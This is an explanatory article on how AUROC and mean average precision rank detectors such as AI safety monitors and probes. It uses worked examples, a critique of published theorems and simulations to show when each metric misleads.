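# AUROC and mean average precision as ranking metrics, and when each misleads in safety evaluation

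## What AUROC and mean average precision measure

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and mean average precision measure the quality of a ranking. Both reach their maximum of 1 when every relevant item ranks above every irrelevant one. AI safety researchers use them to evaluate detectors, including monitors, which score an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions for danger; probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations; and filters that screen documents before a model trains on them.

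Suppose a monitor scores the 1,000 requests a chatbot receives in a day, and the company's reviewers have time to read 50 of them, which is their review budget. They read the 50 with the highest scores. If the monitor halved every score, they would still read the same 50, because the order wouldn't change. The monitor should therefore be evaluated on its ranking, meaning how many of the harmful requests it places near the top.

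If the budget were always 50, it would be enough to count the harmful requests in the top 50. But the budget is usually unknown. A research group that publishes a probe cannot foresee how many items its users will be able to read, and a group that compares many probes wants one figure for each. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (Su, Yuan and Zhu, 2013) describes the same need in medicine, where researchers may have hundreds of candidate biomarkers and cannot sensibly compare hundreds of curves. AUROC and average precision each give a single figure by averaging over the places where a reader might stop. They average in different ways, which causes most of the problems with them.

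Both metrics are much older than the detectors they are now used to evaluate. Radar engineers drew the first receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves during the Second World War. Psychologists then used them to study perception, and radiologists used them to compare imaging systems. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained to radiologists what the area under the curve means, crediting the underlying results to Green and Swets in signal detection and to Bamber in statistics. Average precision comes from document retrieval, where a search engine ranks its results and the goal is to find the relevant documents. It spread through the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that began in 1992 under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Research groups submitted up to 1,000 ranked documents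 for each search topic, assessors judged a pool of the top ones, and the organisers scored the lists. Su and colleagues point out that telling relevant documents from irrelevant ones is mathematically the same problem as telling sick patients from healthy ones. The same is true of telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Counting at one threshold

A positive is an item that has the property sought, such as a harmful request or a deceptive answer. A negative is an item that lacks it. A threshold is a score above which the detector flags an item. Suppose that 20 of the day's 1,000 requests are harmful and that the threshold sits just below the fiftieth score, so that the monitor flags 50 requests. The counts might come out like this:

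| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Negative | 35 | 945 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four ratios from this table carry everything that follows.

- Recall is the share of positives that the monitor flags: 15 of 20, or 0.75. It also goes by the name of true positive rate, and in medicine by that of sensitivity.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags: 35 of 980, or about 3.6%.
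- Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive: 15 of 50, or 0.30.
- Prevalence is the share of all items that are positive: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

The monitor's FPR is only 3.6%, but 70% of the requests it flags for review are harmless. Both figures are based on the same 35 false positives. The FPR divides them by the 980 negatives, while the 70% divides them by the 50 flagged requests, which include the 15 positives that the monitor found. Recall and FPR are each calculated from a single row of the table, but precision uses both rows and therefore depends on prevalence.

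### Lowering the threshold

The table describes a single threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against FPR at every threshold, starting above the highest score, where the monitor flags nothing, and moving down past one item at a time until it flags everything. The curve begins at the bottom left, with both rates at zero, and ends at the top right, with both at one. It goes up a step when the threshold passes a positive and one step to the right when the threshold passes a negative, so a good ranking produces a curve that rises early.

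The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same sweep and is more jagged. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, part of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook on information retrieval, describes its saw-tooth shape, in which each additional negative lowers precision without changing recall and each additional positive raises recall and usually precision.

Both curves can be drawn by hand for ten items, two of them positive. Ranking A has its positives at ranks 1 and 6, and ranking B has them at 3 and 4.

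| Rank | Item in A | Recall, A | Precision, A | Item in B | Recall, B | Precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.5 | 1.00 | negative | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | negative | 0.5 | 0.50 | negative | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | negative | 0.5 | 0.33 | positive | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | negative | 0.5 | 0.25 | positive | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | negative | 0.5 | 0.20 | negative | 1 | 0.40 |
| 6 | positive | 1 | 0.33 | negative | 1 | 0.33 |
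| 7 | negative | 1 | 0.29 | negative | 1 | 0.29 |
| 8 | negative | 1 | 0.25 | negative | 1 | 0.25 |
| 9 | negative | 1 | 0.22 | negative | 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | negative | 1 | 0.20 | negative | 1 | 0.20 |

The ROC curve of A rises to a recall of 0.5, moves right past four of the eight negatives to an FPR of 0.5, rises to a recall of 1, and then moves right to the end. The area under it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The curve of B moves right past two negatives to an FPR of 0.25 and then rises to a recall of 1 before moving right to the end, so the area under it is also 0.75.

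### AUROC as a count of pairs

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. Each step to the right along the curve corresponds to one negative, and the curve's height at that step is the share of positives that score above it. The area is the average of these heights over all negatives, which equals that probability.

To compute it directly, compare every positive with every negative. A pair counts 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ if the two scores are equal and 0 otherwise. With $P$ positives and $N$ negatives,

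$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{sum of the pair counts}}{P \times N}$$

The ten items make 2 × 8 = 16 positive-negative pairs. In ranking A, the positive at rank 1 outranks all eight negatives and the one at rank 6 outranks four, for a total of 12. In ranking B, each positive outranks six negatives, which also totals 12. AUROC is therefore 12/16 = 0.75 for both rankings. Each pair in which the negative ranks higher lowers AUROC by 1/16, wherever it occurs in the list, so AUROC is the same whether one positive has four negatives above it and the other has none, or each has two.

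Hanley and McNeil did this calculation on real data. One reader had rated CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Of these patients, 51 were abnormal and 58 were normal, which makes 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal patient. By their counts, the reader put 2,487 pairs in the right order and 161 in the wrong order, and gave both scans the same rating in the other 310. Counting each tie as one half gives a total of 2,642, and dividing by 2,958 gives an AUROC of 0.893. This equals the area under the ROC curve when straight lines join its points.

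That calculation uses only the order of the scores, so it needs no assumption about how either group's scores are distributed. For the same reason, a high AUROC does not guarantee that a monitor's score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm, or that a threshold fixed this month will flag the same share of requests next month. Ties can also affect the area. A smooth curve fitted to the same CT ratings had an area of 0.911, and Hanley and McNeil attributed the difference to the coarseness of the five-point scale. A language model that rates suspicion from 1 to 10 will also produce ties.

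Green and Swets had reached the same probability through experiments in which an observer receives two stimuli, one pure noise and the other noise with a signal, and has to pick the one with the signal. The area under the ROC curve equals the share of these choices that the observer gets right. The reviewers' work is very different, because they get a long list of requests, nearly all of them harmless, rather than a pair with one harmful and one harmless request.

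### Average precision

Average precision (AP) starts from the positives. Go down the list, stop at each positive, write down the precision at that point, and take the mean of these values over all the positives. If the $i$-th positive stands at rank $r_i$, the precision there is $i/r_i$, and without ties

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

For ranking A this is (1/1 + 2/6)/2, or 0.67. For ranking B it is (1/3 + 2/4)/2, or 0.42.

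Average precision divides by the number of all positives, including any that the system never returned. A search engine that stops after 1,000 documents gets a zero for each relevant document it left out. The first published definition of the TREC measure mistakenly divided by the number of relevant documents retrieved, which would have let a system improve its score by returning fewer documents.

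So the two rankings have the same AUROC, but A has a much higher AP. Which ranking is better depends on how many items the reviewer can read. A reviewer with time for one item finds a harmful request with A and none with B. A reviewer who can read four items and must find every harmful request needs B, which has both in the first four, because A leaves one at rank 6. A reviewer who reads three items finds one harmful request with either ranking. Choosing the ranking with the higher AP would therefore be wrong for the reviewer who reads four items, and AUROC would not help that reviewer or the one who reads a single item.

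AP is closely related to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), and many papers treat the two as the same. Su and colleagues equate them in theory, defining AP for a continuous curve as the integral of precision over recall. On a finite list, AP estimates that area by adding up rectangles, one for each positive, each as wide as the rise in recall and as high as the precision at that positive. Other ways of drawing the curve between points give different areas. Joining the points of ranking B with straight lines, for example, gives 0.29 instead of 0.42. The early TREC evaluations used interpolated precision, which replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision found at that level or any later one. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* justifies this on the grounds that almost anybody would look at a few more documents if that raised the share of relevant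 ones. With interpolated precision, ranking B has a precision of 0.50 at every recall level, and therefore an area of 0.50.

The conventions give values from 0.29 to 0.50 for the same ranking of ten items. With hundreds of positives, the steps are small and the values are much closer. But a safety test set may have only a few dozen positives, so readers comparing the AUPRC in one paper with the AP in another should check how each was computed.

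### What a useless detector scores

A detector that ranks items at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, because a random positive is as likely to rank below a random negative as above it. For AP, the chance level is about the prevalence. Su and colleagues derive this by observing that a random test finds positives at a constant rate, so precision, and therefore its average, equals the prevalence at every depth of the list. An AP of 0.30 is poor when half the items are positive, but for the monitor above, with a prevalence of 2%, it would be about fifteen times the prevalence.

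The average AP of a random ranking equals the prevalence only in the limit of a long list. In a short list the average is higher, because a positive that lands on rank 1 by chance contributes a precision of 1, and positives that land low don't offset this. Averaging AP over all 45 ways of placing two positives among ten items gives 0.37, where the prevalence is 0.20. Ranking B's AP of 0.42 is hardly better than that, although its AUROC is halfway between chance and perfect. For 20 positives among 1,000 items, the random average is 0.026 and the prevalence is 0.020, a gap that few evaluators would notice.

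If a detector gives all ten items the same score, the scores don't put them in any order, so Su and colleagues' formula for ties treats them as a single group. The precision of the group is 2/10, so AP is exactly 0.20. All 16 pairs are tied, so AUROC is exactly 0.5. Software that breaks ties arbitrarily, such as by the order of the items in the file, can return different values.

### Taking the mean

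Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of several AP values. In retrieval there is one for each query, because each query produces its own ranking of the collection:

$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\text{AP}_q$$

A content classifier that scores each text separately for hate, self-harm and weapons produces one ranking per harm category, and mean average precision is the average precision (AP) averaged across those categories. A probe with a single score and a single test set has only one AP, so there is no mean to take.

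Every query has the same weight in the mean, so a category with five positives counts as much as one with five thousand. According to *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a single system's AP commonly ranges from 0.1 on some queries to 0.7 on others, and AP varies less between systems on the same query than between queries for the same system. Much of an AP value therefore reflects how hard the query is. A representative good system at TREC-8 had an mAP of 0.2553 over 50 queries, which looks very poor out of context. This is one reason to compare mAP values only on the same test set.

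Because each query has its own list, mAP doesn't require scores to be comparable between lists. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) notes that mAP can therefore be perfect even if all the positives of one query score below all the negatives of another. It proposes global average precision, which puts every pair of query and candidate into one list and computes a single AP. Global average precision suits a company that applies one threshold across all its harm categories, while mAP is adequate if each category has its own threshold.

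### Measures at a chosen depth

An evaluator who knows roughly where the reading will stop can use a measure that takes this into account. Recall at 1% FPR is the recall when the threshold is set so that the detector flags at most 1% of negatives. For the monitor with 980 negatives, that allows nine false alarms. For the ten-item rankings, which have eight negatives, it allows none, and recall is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. At 25% FPR, which allows two false alarms, recall stays at 0.5 for A and rises to 1 for B.

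Precision within a review budget, called precision at $k$ in retrieval, is the share of positives among the items that someone reads. It is practical because nobody needs to know how many positives remain unread. However, its maximum can be well below 1. With 20 harmful requests and a budget of 50, even a perfect monitor reaches only 0.40, so the 0.30 in the table of counts is better than it looks. The textbook makes the same point about search and adds that precision at $k$ is the least stable of the common measures and averages badly over queries, because the number of relevant documents strongly affects it.

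Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to some limit on the FPR. It drops the part of the curve where a detector flags, say, half of all harmless requests, which no company would accept. Su and colleagues find it "somewhat unsatisfying" because the limit has to be chosen beforehand and the choice is subjective. A company with a fixed number of reviewers can use its review budget to set the limit, at least roughly. But partial AUROC still averages over every threshold up to the limit, and the reviewers work at only one of them. For example, with the limit at an FPR of 25%, ranking A has half of the available area and ranking B has none, even though the threshold at an FPR of exactly 25% catches both positives in B and only one in A.

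## What can be proved about the two measures

Rankings A and B have the same AUROC, 0.75, but their APs are 0.67 and 0.42. Longer rankings can also differ this way. Both measures can be written as averages over the positives, which shows how each weights different parts of the ranking.

### Two averages over the same positives

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues against the common belief in machine learning that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. Its first theorem expresses both AUROC and AUPRC using the false positive rate when the threshold is set at each positive example's score.

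Put the threshold at the score of one positive. The FPR there is the share of negatives that rank above it, so one minus the FPR is the share that rank below it. AUROC, as the chance that a random positive outranks a random negative, is the mean of that second share over all positives. Writing $\text{FPR}_i$ for the FPR at the $i$-th positive,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\text{FPR}_i$$

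AP is the mean precision at the same thresholds, and precision is one minus the share of flagged items that are negative. In a list of $n$ items with prevalence $\pi$, the detector flags $n(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}_i$ negatives at the $i$-th positive. It flags $nF_i$ items altogether, where $F_i$ is the share of all items flagged. Dividing the first number by the second and averaging over the positives gives

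$$\text{AP} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{\text{FPR}_i}{F_i}$$

McDermott and colleagues prove this for continuous scores, using expectations instead of sums and AUPRC instead of AP. The formula is exact on a finite list as long as $F_i$ counts the positive itself.

In ranking A, the FPR is 0 at the first positive and 0.5 at the second. In ranking B, it is 0.25 at both. The mean FPR is therefore 0.25 in both rankings, and AUROC, which is one minus that mean, is 0.75. AP first divides each FPR by the share of items flagged at that point. The results are 0/0.1 and 0.5/0.6 for A, with a mean of 0.42, and 0.25/0.3 and 0.25/0.4 for B, with a mean of 0.73. Multiplying each mean by 0.8, the share of negatives, and subtracting from one gives an AP of 0.67 for A and 0.42 for B.

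AP, unlike AUROC, divides the FPR by the fraction of items flagged, so an FPR of 0.25 lowers AP more when the detector has flagged 30% of the items than when it has flagged 40%. Near the top of a long list this fraction is very small, and a few false alarms there can remove most of the precision.

### What one repair is worth

The paper's second theorem concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is swapping a positive with the negative immediately above it. According to the theorem, every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more when the pair has higher scores.

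The half about AUROC follows from the count of pairs, since a repair corrects exactly one pair and so adds $1/(PN)$.

For AP, suppose the $k$-th positive moves from rank $r+1$ to rank $r$. Its precision rises from $k/(r+1)$ to $k/r$, and no other positive's precision changes. AP therefore gains

$$\frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{k}{r}-\frac{k}{r+1}\right) = \frac{k}{P\,r(r+1)}$$

The denominator grows roughly with the square of the depth, so the gain usually shrinks on the way down, as the theorem requires. But $k$ grows too, and sometimes it grows faster. Take a list whose only two positives stand at ranks 10 and 12:

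| | Ranks of the positives | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 10 and 12 | 0.133 |
| After repairing the upper mistake | 9 and 12 | 0.139 |
| After repairing the lower mistake | 10 and 11 | 0.141 |

The lower repair is worth more, which contradicts the theorem. The contradiction doesn't depend on using AP to estimate the area. The paper's formula, read literally, counts only items that score strictly above the threshold. On that reading, the upper repair gains nothing, because the first positive has no positives above it before or after the repair, while the lower repair still gains something.

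The trouble is in the proof, which the paper gives in an appendix. It correctly observes that a repair removes one false positive, at one threshold only. It then argues that AUPRC weights false positives by the inverse of the share flagged, so the gain must be proportional to that inverse. This would make the gain $1/(r+1)$, divided by $P$. But the positive has moved up one rank, so the share flagged at its score has fallen as well, from $r+1$ items to $r$. The proof leaves that out. With both changes included, the gain is

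$$\frac{1}{P}\cdot\frac{k}{r}\cdot\frac{1}{r+1}$$

which is the gain in the proof multiplied by $k/r$, the precision at that positive after the repair.

The corrected formula shows that repairing the upper of two mistakes raises average precision more than repairing the lower one, provided that precision after the repair is at least as high for the upper mistake. This condition holds for most reasonably good detectors, since precision normally falls as the threshold is lowered. The condition fails where precision rises with depth, as it does between ranks 9 and 11 in the example.

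The same problem can occur in longer lists. Suppose a monitor gives its 100 highest scores to harmless questions about computer security, and that below them harmful and harmless requests alternate, starting with a harmful one, until it has ranked 100 harmful requests. Every harmful request then has a harmless one immediately above it. Swapping the first such pair moves the harmful request from rank 101 to rank 100 and adds $1/(100 \times 101)$ to the sum that is divided by $P$ to give AP. The swap that raises AP most is that of the 49th harmful request, at rank 197, which adds nearly 13 times as much. When a monitor fails at the top of the list in this way, AP therefore increases most from swaps far below the failure.

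This weakens the theorem, but the contrast that McDermott and colleagues draw from it still holds. AUROC gives every repair equal weight, while AP usually gives more weight to repairs higher in the ranking. They also use the theorem to prove their fairness theorem, which concerns groups with different prevalence.

They draw on this contrast to recommend when to use each measure. When nobody knows how a detector will be used, they recommend AUROC, because there is no reason to value correcting one ranking mistake over another. They also recommend it when missed positives do serious harm, as in cancer screening, because the threshold will then be low and ranking mistakes among the highest scores won't change who is missed. AUPRC suits cases where false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not at issue, such as choosing a few candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

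The first recommendation is the hardest to apply to monitors. A research group may not know whether its users can read 20 items or 200, but it usually knows that they can't read half of them. If a company's reviewers can read only 50 items, the only correction to the order of two adjacent items that changes what they read is the one between ranks 50 and 51. AUROC gives that correction the same weight as one at rank 900. AP usually gives it more, but the weight still depends on how many positives rank above it, not on the budget.

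### Equal AUROC, unequal precision at the top

A single repair is a small change. Su and colleagues compare whole rankings, using the simplest model in which a detector does well at first and then worse. The detector has precision $\beta$ over the top share $\alpha$ of the list. The remaining positives are spread evenly over the rest. They call $\beta$ the momentum of the test and $\alpha$ its stamina, and they derive

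$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(\beta-\pi)\,\alpha}{2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

The product $(\beta-\pi)\alpha$ is the surplus of positives in the top group over a random selection of the same size, as a share of the whole list. At a given prevalence, AUROC in this model depends only on this surplus.

Two tests each rank 1,000 items, 100 of them positive. The first has precision 0.5 over its top 100 items, so they contain 50 positives, 40 more than the 10 expected in a random 100. The second has precision 0.9 over its top 50 items, so they contain 45 positives, which is also 40 more than the 5 expected in a random 50.

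| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top group | 0.5 over 100 items | 0.9 over 50 items |
| Positives in the rest | 50 of 900 | 55 of 950 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| AP | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Positives found by reading 50 items | 25 | 45 |
| Positives found by reading 100 items | 50 | 48 |
| Positives found by reading 500 items | 72 | 71 |

A reviewer who reads 50 items finds 20 more positives with the second test, while one who reads 100 or 500 finds one or two more with the first. The two tests have the same AUROC because the first test's small advantage over a long stretch of the list offsets the second test's large advantage over a short one. AP is clearly higher for the second test, which most people who can review only a limited number of items would also prefer here.

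The AP values in the table come from the exact formula for the model, which Su and colleagues then simplify. Rescale each measure so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. Their approximation is

$$\frac{\text{AP}-\pi}{1-\pi} \approx \beta\,(2\,\text{AUROC}-1)$$

Rescaled AP is about equal to rescaled AUROC multiplied by the initial precision. This approximation is rough when the top group is small, because it replaces $\log\alpha$ with $\alpha-1$. For the two tests it gives APs of 0.30 and 0.46, both too low. It was also tried outside the model, on 500 simulated scores drawn from two overlapping normal distributions, with weak and strong tests at prevalences of 0.1 and 0.5. The ratio of the two rescaled measures was still a good guide to the initial precision.

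AUROC and AP can also rank real tests in opposite orders. Su and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which more than 42,000 women had both digital and film mammograms, with 335 confirmed breast cancers at the 15-month follow-up. Digital mammography had the higher AUROC, 0.753 against 0.735, and film had the higher AP, 0.166 against 0.144. However, the standard errors of the two APs were about 0.02, and Su and colleagues lacked the paired scores needed for a formal test, so we can't tell from these data which technology was better by either measure.

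### Why AP moves with prevalence

AP also depends on something that is no part of the detector's skill. Of $n$ items, $n\pi$ are positive, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its recall. The other $n(1-\pi)$ are negative, and it flags a share of those equal to its FPR. Hence

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{Recall}}{\pi \times \text{Recall} + (1-\pi)\times\text{FPR}}$$

The monitor that flagged 50 requests out of 1,000 had a precision of 0.30 at a prevalence of 2%. With the same recall and FPR, its precision would be 0.70 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.04 at 0.2%.

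Recall and FPR don't depend on the prevalence $\pi$, so changing $\pi$ leaves AUROC the same but changes AP through precision. One exception is the precision at the score of a positive that outranks every negative. FPR is zero there, so precision is 1 at any prevalence.

Su and colleagues demonstrate this with two blood markers for prostate cancer, measured in 83 patients and 82 healthy people. They lowered the prevalence artificially by copying the healthy people's records. Going from ten copies of each record to a hundred took the prevalence from about 9% to 1%. AUROC stayed at 0.783 for one marker and 0.857 for the other. The AP of the first fell only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.571, while that of the second collapsed from 0.370 to 0.062. The first marker must have ranked some patients above every healthy person, or its AP could not have stayed so high. (The AUROC printed for the first marker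 before any copying is 0.849, which copying can't explain, so the comparison between ten and a hundred copies is the safer one.)

An evaluator can use a similar calculation to estimate, from a balanced test set, the AP in a deployment where positives are rare. The evaluator computes the precision at each positive from its recall, its FPR and the prevalence expected in deployment, then averages these precisions. At a prevalence of 2% instead of 20%, ranking A's AP would be 0.52 and ranking B's 0.06.

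The formula also qualifies the claim by McDermott and colleagues that class imbalance isn't what separates the two measures. The constant $(1-\pi)$ in their identity can't change the order of two detectors on one test set, but prevalence also affects the share flagged, $F = \pi \times \text{Recall} + (1-\pi)\times\text{FPR}$, and this can change the order. Suppose one detector ranks half the positives above all negatives and half below them, and another ranks every positive just below the top 10% of negatives. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, AP is higher for the second, at 0.76 against 0.71. At a prevalence of 1%, it is higher for the first, at 0.50 against 0.05. McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone doesn't make AP the better measure, but rarity does change how much weight AP gives to the top of the list.

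These results assume that only the proportions of positives and negatives change, while the examples within each class stay the same. A monitor tested on ordinary questions may, once deployed, receive difficult but harmless ones, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. The FPR then changes at every threshold, and so does AUROC.

### When the curves cross

The two measures can't disagree about which of two detectors is better when one detector's curve dominates the other's, meaning it is at least as high everywhere. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) proves that, for a fixed set of positives and negatives, one detector's curve dominates another's in ROC space exactly when it dominates in precision-recall space.

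The proof compares the detectors at equal recall, where both have found the same number of positives. The one with fewer false positives therefore has both a lower FPR and higher precision. So at any recall above zero, a detector is better in ROC space exactly when it is better in precision-recall space.

If one detector's curve dominates another's, its AUROC and AP are both at least as high. So are its recall at any FPR and its precision within any budget. The measures can disagree only when the curves cross. The ROC curves of rankings A and B cross, because A has the lower FPR at a recall of 0.5 and B has the lower FPR at a recall of 1.

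Davis and Goadrich construct an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives in which the two areas favor different detectors. The first detector has an AUROC of 0.813 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.514. The second has an AUROC of 0.875 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.038, so an engineer tuning for AUROC would pick it. The first detector ranks over half of the positives very high. The second doesn't, but it does better further down the ranking.

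Two detectors' curves probably cross in most comparisons. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that researchers mostly compare detectors of similar quality, often successive versions of the same one, and that similar curves are likely to cross somewhere. He cites a comparison by Provost and colleagues of several classifiers on ten datasets, in which one classifier dominated the rest on only one dataset. Plotting both curves shows whether they cross, and if they don't, there is no need to argue about which measure to use.

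Joining points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines can badly overstate the area under it. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, where the only known point has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. A straight line from that point to the end of the curve gives an area of about 0.50. But if the detector goes from that point to flagging everything at a constant ratio of negatives to positives, it flags about 130 negatives for each additional positive. Its precision therefore drops almost at once, and the correct area is 0.031.

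### Whether AUROC is coherent

Hand's more fundamental objection to AUROC than crossing curves concerns the costs of errors. Suppose a missed positive and a false alarm each have a cost, and correct decisions have none. If an item with a certain score has probability $p$ of being positive, flagging it has the lower expected cost when $p$ times the cost of a miss exceeds $1-p$ times the cost of a false alarm. Each ratio of the two costs therefore has its own best threshold.

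An evaluator who doesn't know how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm can average the lowest achievable cost over many cost ratios. Hand shows that AUROC amounts to such an average, with each threshold weighted by the number of items that have that score. But the cost ratio corresponding to a threshold depends on $p$, and the number of items with each $p$ depends on the detector. AUROC therefore averages over different cost ratios for different detectors, although the ratio should depend only on the problem. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person's height.

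The two tests with an AUROC of 0.72 illustrate the objection. In the first, 10% of the items have $p = 0.5$, which corresponds to a miss costing the same as a false alarm, and the other 90% have $p$ of about 0.056, which corresponds to a miss costing 17 times as much. The average behind its AUROC therefore gives those two cost ratios weights of 10% and 90%. In the second, the average gives 5% of the weight to a ratio at which a false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss, and 95% to one at which a miss costs about 16 times as much as a false alarm.

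The two tests no longer tie when errors are weighted the same way for both tests. If a miss counts as much as a false alarm, the first test makes 100 errors at its best threshold and the second makes 60. If a miss counts ten times as much, the first test is slightly better, with a weighted error total of 550 against 555.

Hand's remedy is the H measure, which averages over the same distribution of cost ratios for every detector. *An Empirical Evaluation of Ranking Measures With Respect to Robustness to Noise* (Berrar, 2014) gives the default weights as proportional to $c(1-c)$, where $c$ is the cost of a miss divided by the sum of the two costs. The weights peak where the costs are equal. Less than 3% of the weight falls on cases where a miss costs more than nine times as much as a false alarm, which seems a strange default for a monitor for attempts to build weapons. Hand says that researchers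 with an informed view of the costs should use their own distribution and also report the standard H measure.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that users find each detector's best threshold for every cost ratio. They consider this too optimistic, since users may not know how to find that threshold, and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on later data. They also note that the objection does not apply to AUROC as a measure of ranking, because the probability that a random positive outranks a random negative means the same thing for every detector.

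They then drop the assumption. Let the cost ratio vary independently of the threshold, with $c$ equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and set the threshold at the score of an item picked at random. With costs scaled to add up to 2, the expected loss is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \frac{\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2}{2}$$

The second term is the same for every detector on a given test set, so a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss. The costs also have the same distribution for all detectors.

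This answers the charge of incoherence, but the interpretation is of little use to someone running a monitor. Setting the threshold at a random item's score is the same as drawing the review budget at random, with every number from 1 to $n$ equally likely. Averaging over the costs turns the loss into the error rate. For the two tests above, this is 0.46, because a budget drawn this way usually means flagging hundreds of harmless items. Even a perfect ranking would only reduce it to 0.41. AUROC is therefore a coherent summary for a user whose budget is as likely to be 970 requests as 30.

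AUROC remained in use after the dispute. According to Berrar, Hand has since shown that AUROC can be coherent, though only under assumptions that may fail in real applications. In Berrar's own experiments with noisy synthetic and real data, AUROC was overall the most robust of the established measures he compared, which included the H measure. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) suggest starting from what is known about the conditions of use, choosing thresholds by a method that fits that knowledge, and comparing the expected losses, which is more practical than looking for one correct measure.

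### Calibration and the chosen threshold

AUROC and AP depend only on the order of the scores, but choosing a threshold requires the scores themselves. A detector can therefore have a perfect AUROC or AP and still be uncalibrated, meaning that its scores don't match the actual share of positives.

Berrar gives an example with three models that each rank four cases perfectly, so all three have an AUROC and an AP of 1. The first model gives the positives a score of 1 and the negatives 0, while the second gives them 0.7 and 0.4. The sums of squared errors for the three models are 0, 0.50 and 0.18. Berrar doesn't consider this a flaw in AUROC, because comparing the scores directly would mean assuming that the models use the same scale.

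But a company that installs a monitor has to know the scale of its scores. With the second model, a threshold of 0.8 carried over from another monitor would flag nothing, a threshold of 0.3 would flag everything, and any threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 would separate the cases perfectly. To find out which of these is happening, the company has to measure recall and FPR at the threshold it has set.

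## Simulated rankings in which a high score hides a failure

The proofs show that AUROC and AP can disagree, but not by how much for a detector of ordinary quality. Simulation can measure the size of the disagreement. Whoever writes the simulation chooses the score distribution, so they can calculate the exact recall at any threshold.

### Two normal curves

The usual simulation draws each negative's score from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each positive's score from another normal distribution whose mean is higher by $\Delta$. Su and colleagues call this the customary way to simulate a diagnostic test. A larger $\Delta$ simulates a stronger detector.

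Fixing the negatives' curve costs nothing, because shifting or stretching all the scores leaves their order alone. But the customary version also gives the positives a standard deviation of 1, and that is a real assumption. It means that harmful requests vary in how suspicious they look exactly as much as harmless ones do. To relax it, let the positives have a standard deviation, or spread, of $\sigma$. The score of a random positive minus that of a random negative then has mean $\Delta$ and variance $1+\sigma^2$, and AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

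$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$. For recall at 1% FPR, put the threshold at 2.326, the score that 1% of negatives exceed:

$$\text{Recall at 1\% FPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-2.326}{\sigma}\right)$$

The model can fit scores that aren't normally distributed if a single order-preserving transformation would make both groups normal, because such a transformation changes neither AUROC nor AP. The model still excludes many patterns of scores. For example, it draws all positives from one normal distribution, so it can't include a separate group of harmful requests that the monitor fails to recognise.

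In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) work through 15 constructed cases and warn that such cases isolate mechanisms but don't estimate how often each one occurs in published studies.

### Equal AUROC, unequal tops

Three monitors each have an AUROC of 0.95, but their positives have spreads of 0.5, 1 and 2. The AUROC formula gives $\Delta$ for each monitor, which we can use to calculate the remaining values.

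| | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1 | Spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta$ | 1.84 | 2.33 | 3.68 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 0.6% | 22% | 62% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 16% | 50% | 75% |
| Recall at 10% FPR | 87% | 85% | 88% |
| Recall at 20% FPR | 98% | 93% | 92% |
| AP at 2% prevalence | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The monitors perform almost identically at 10% FPR, but at 1% FPR one catches three quarters of the harmful requests and another catches a sixth.

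With a spread of 2, many harmful requests are blatant and score far above almost every harmless one, while about 3% score below the average harmless request. With a spread of 0.5, nearly all harmful requests look mildly suspicious, and when harmful requests are rare, most of the very highest scores go to unusual harmless requests. A monitor might produce the second pattern if attackers worded their requests carefully and its harmless users included crime novelists.

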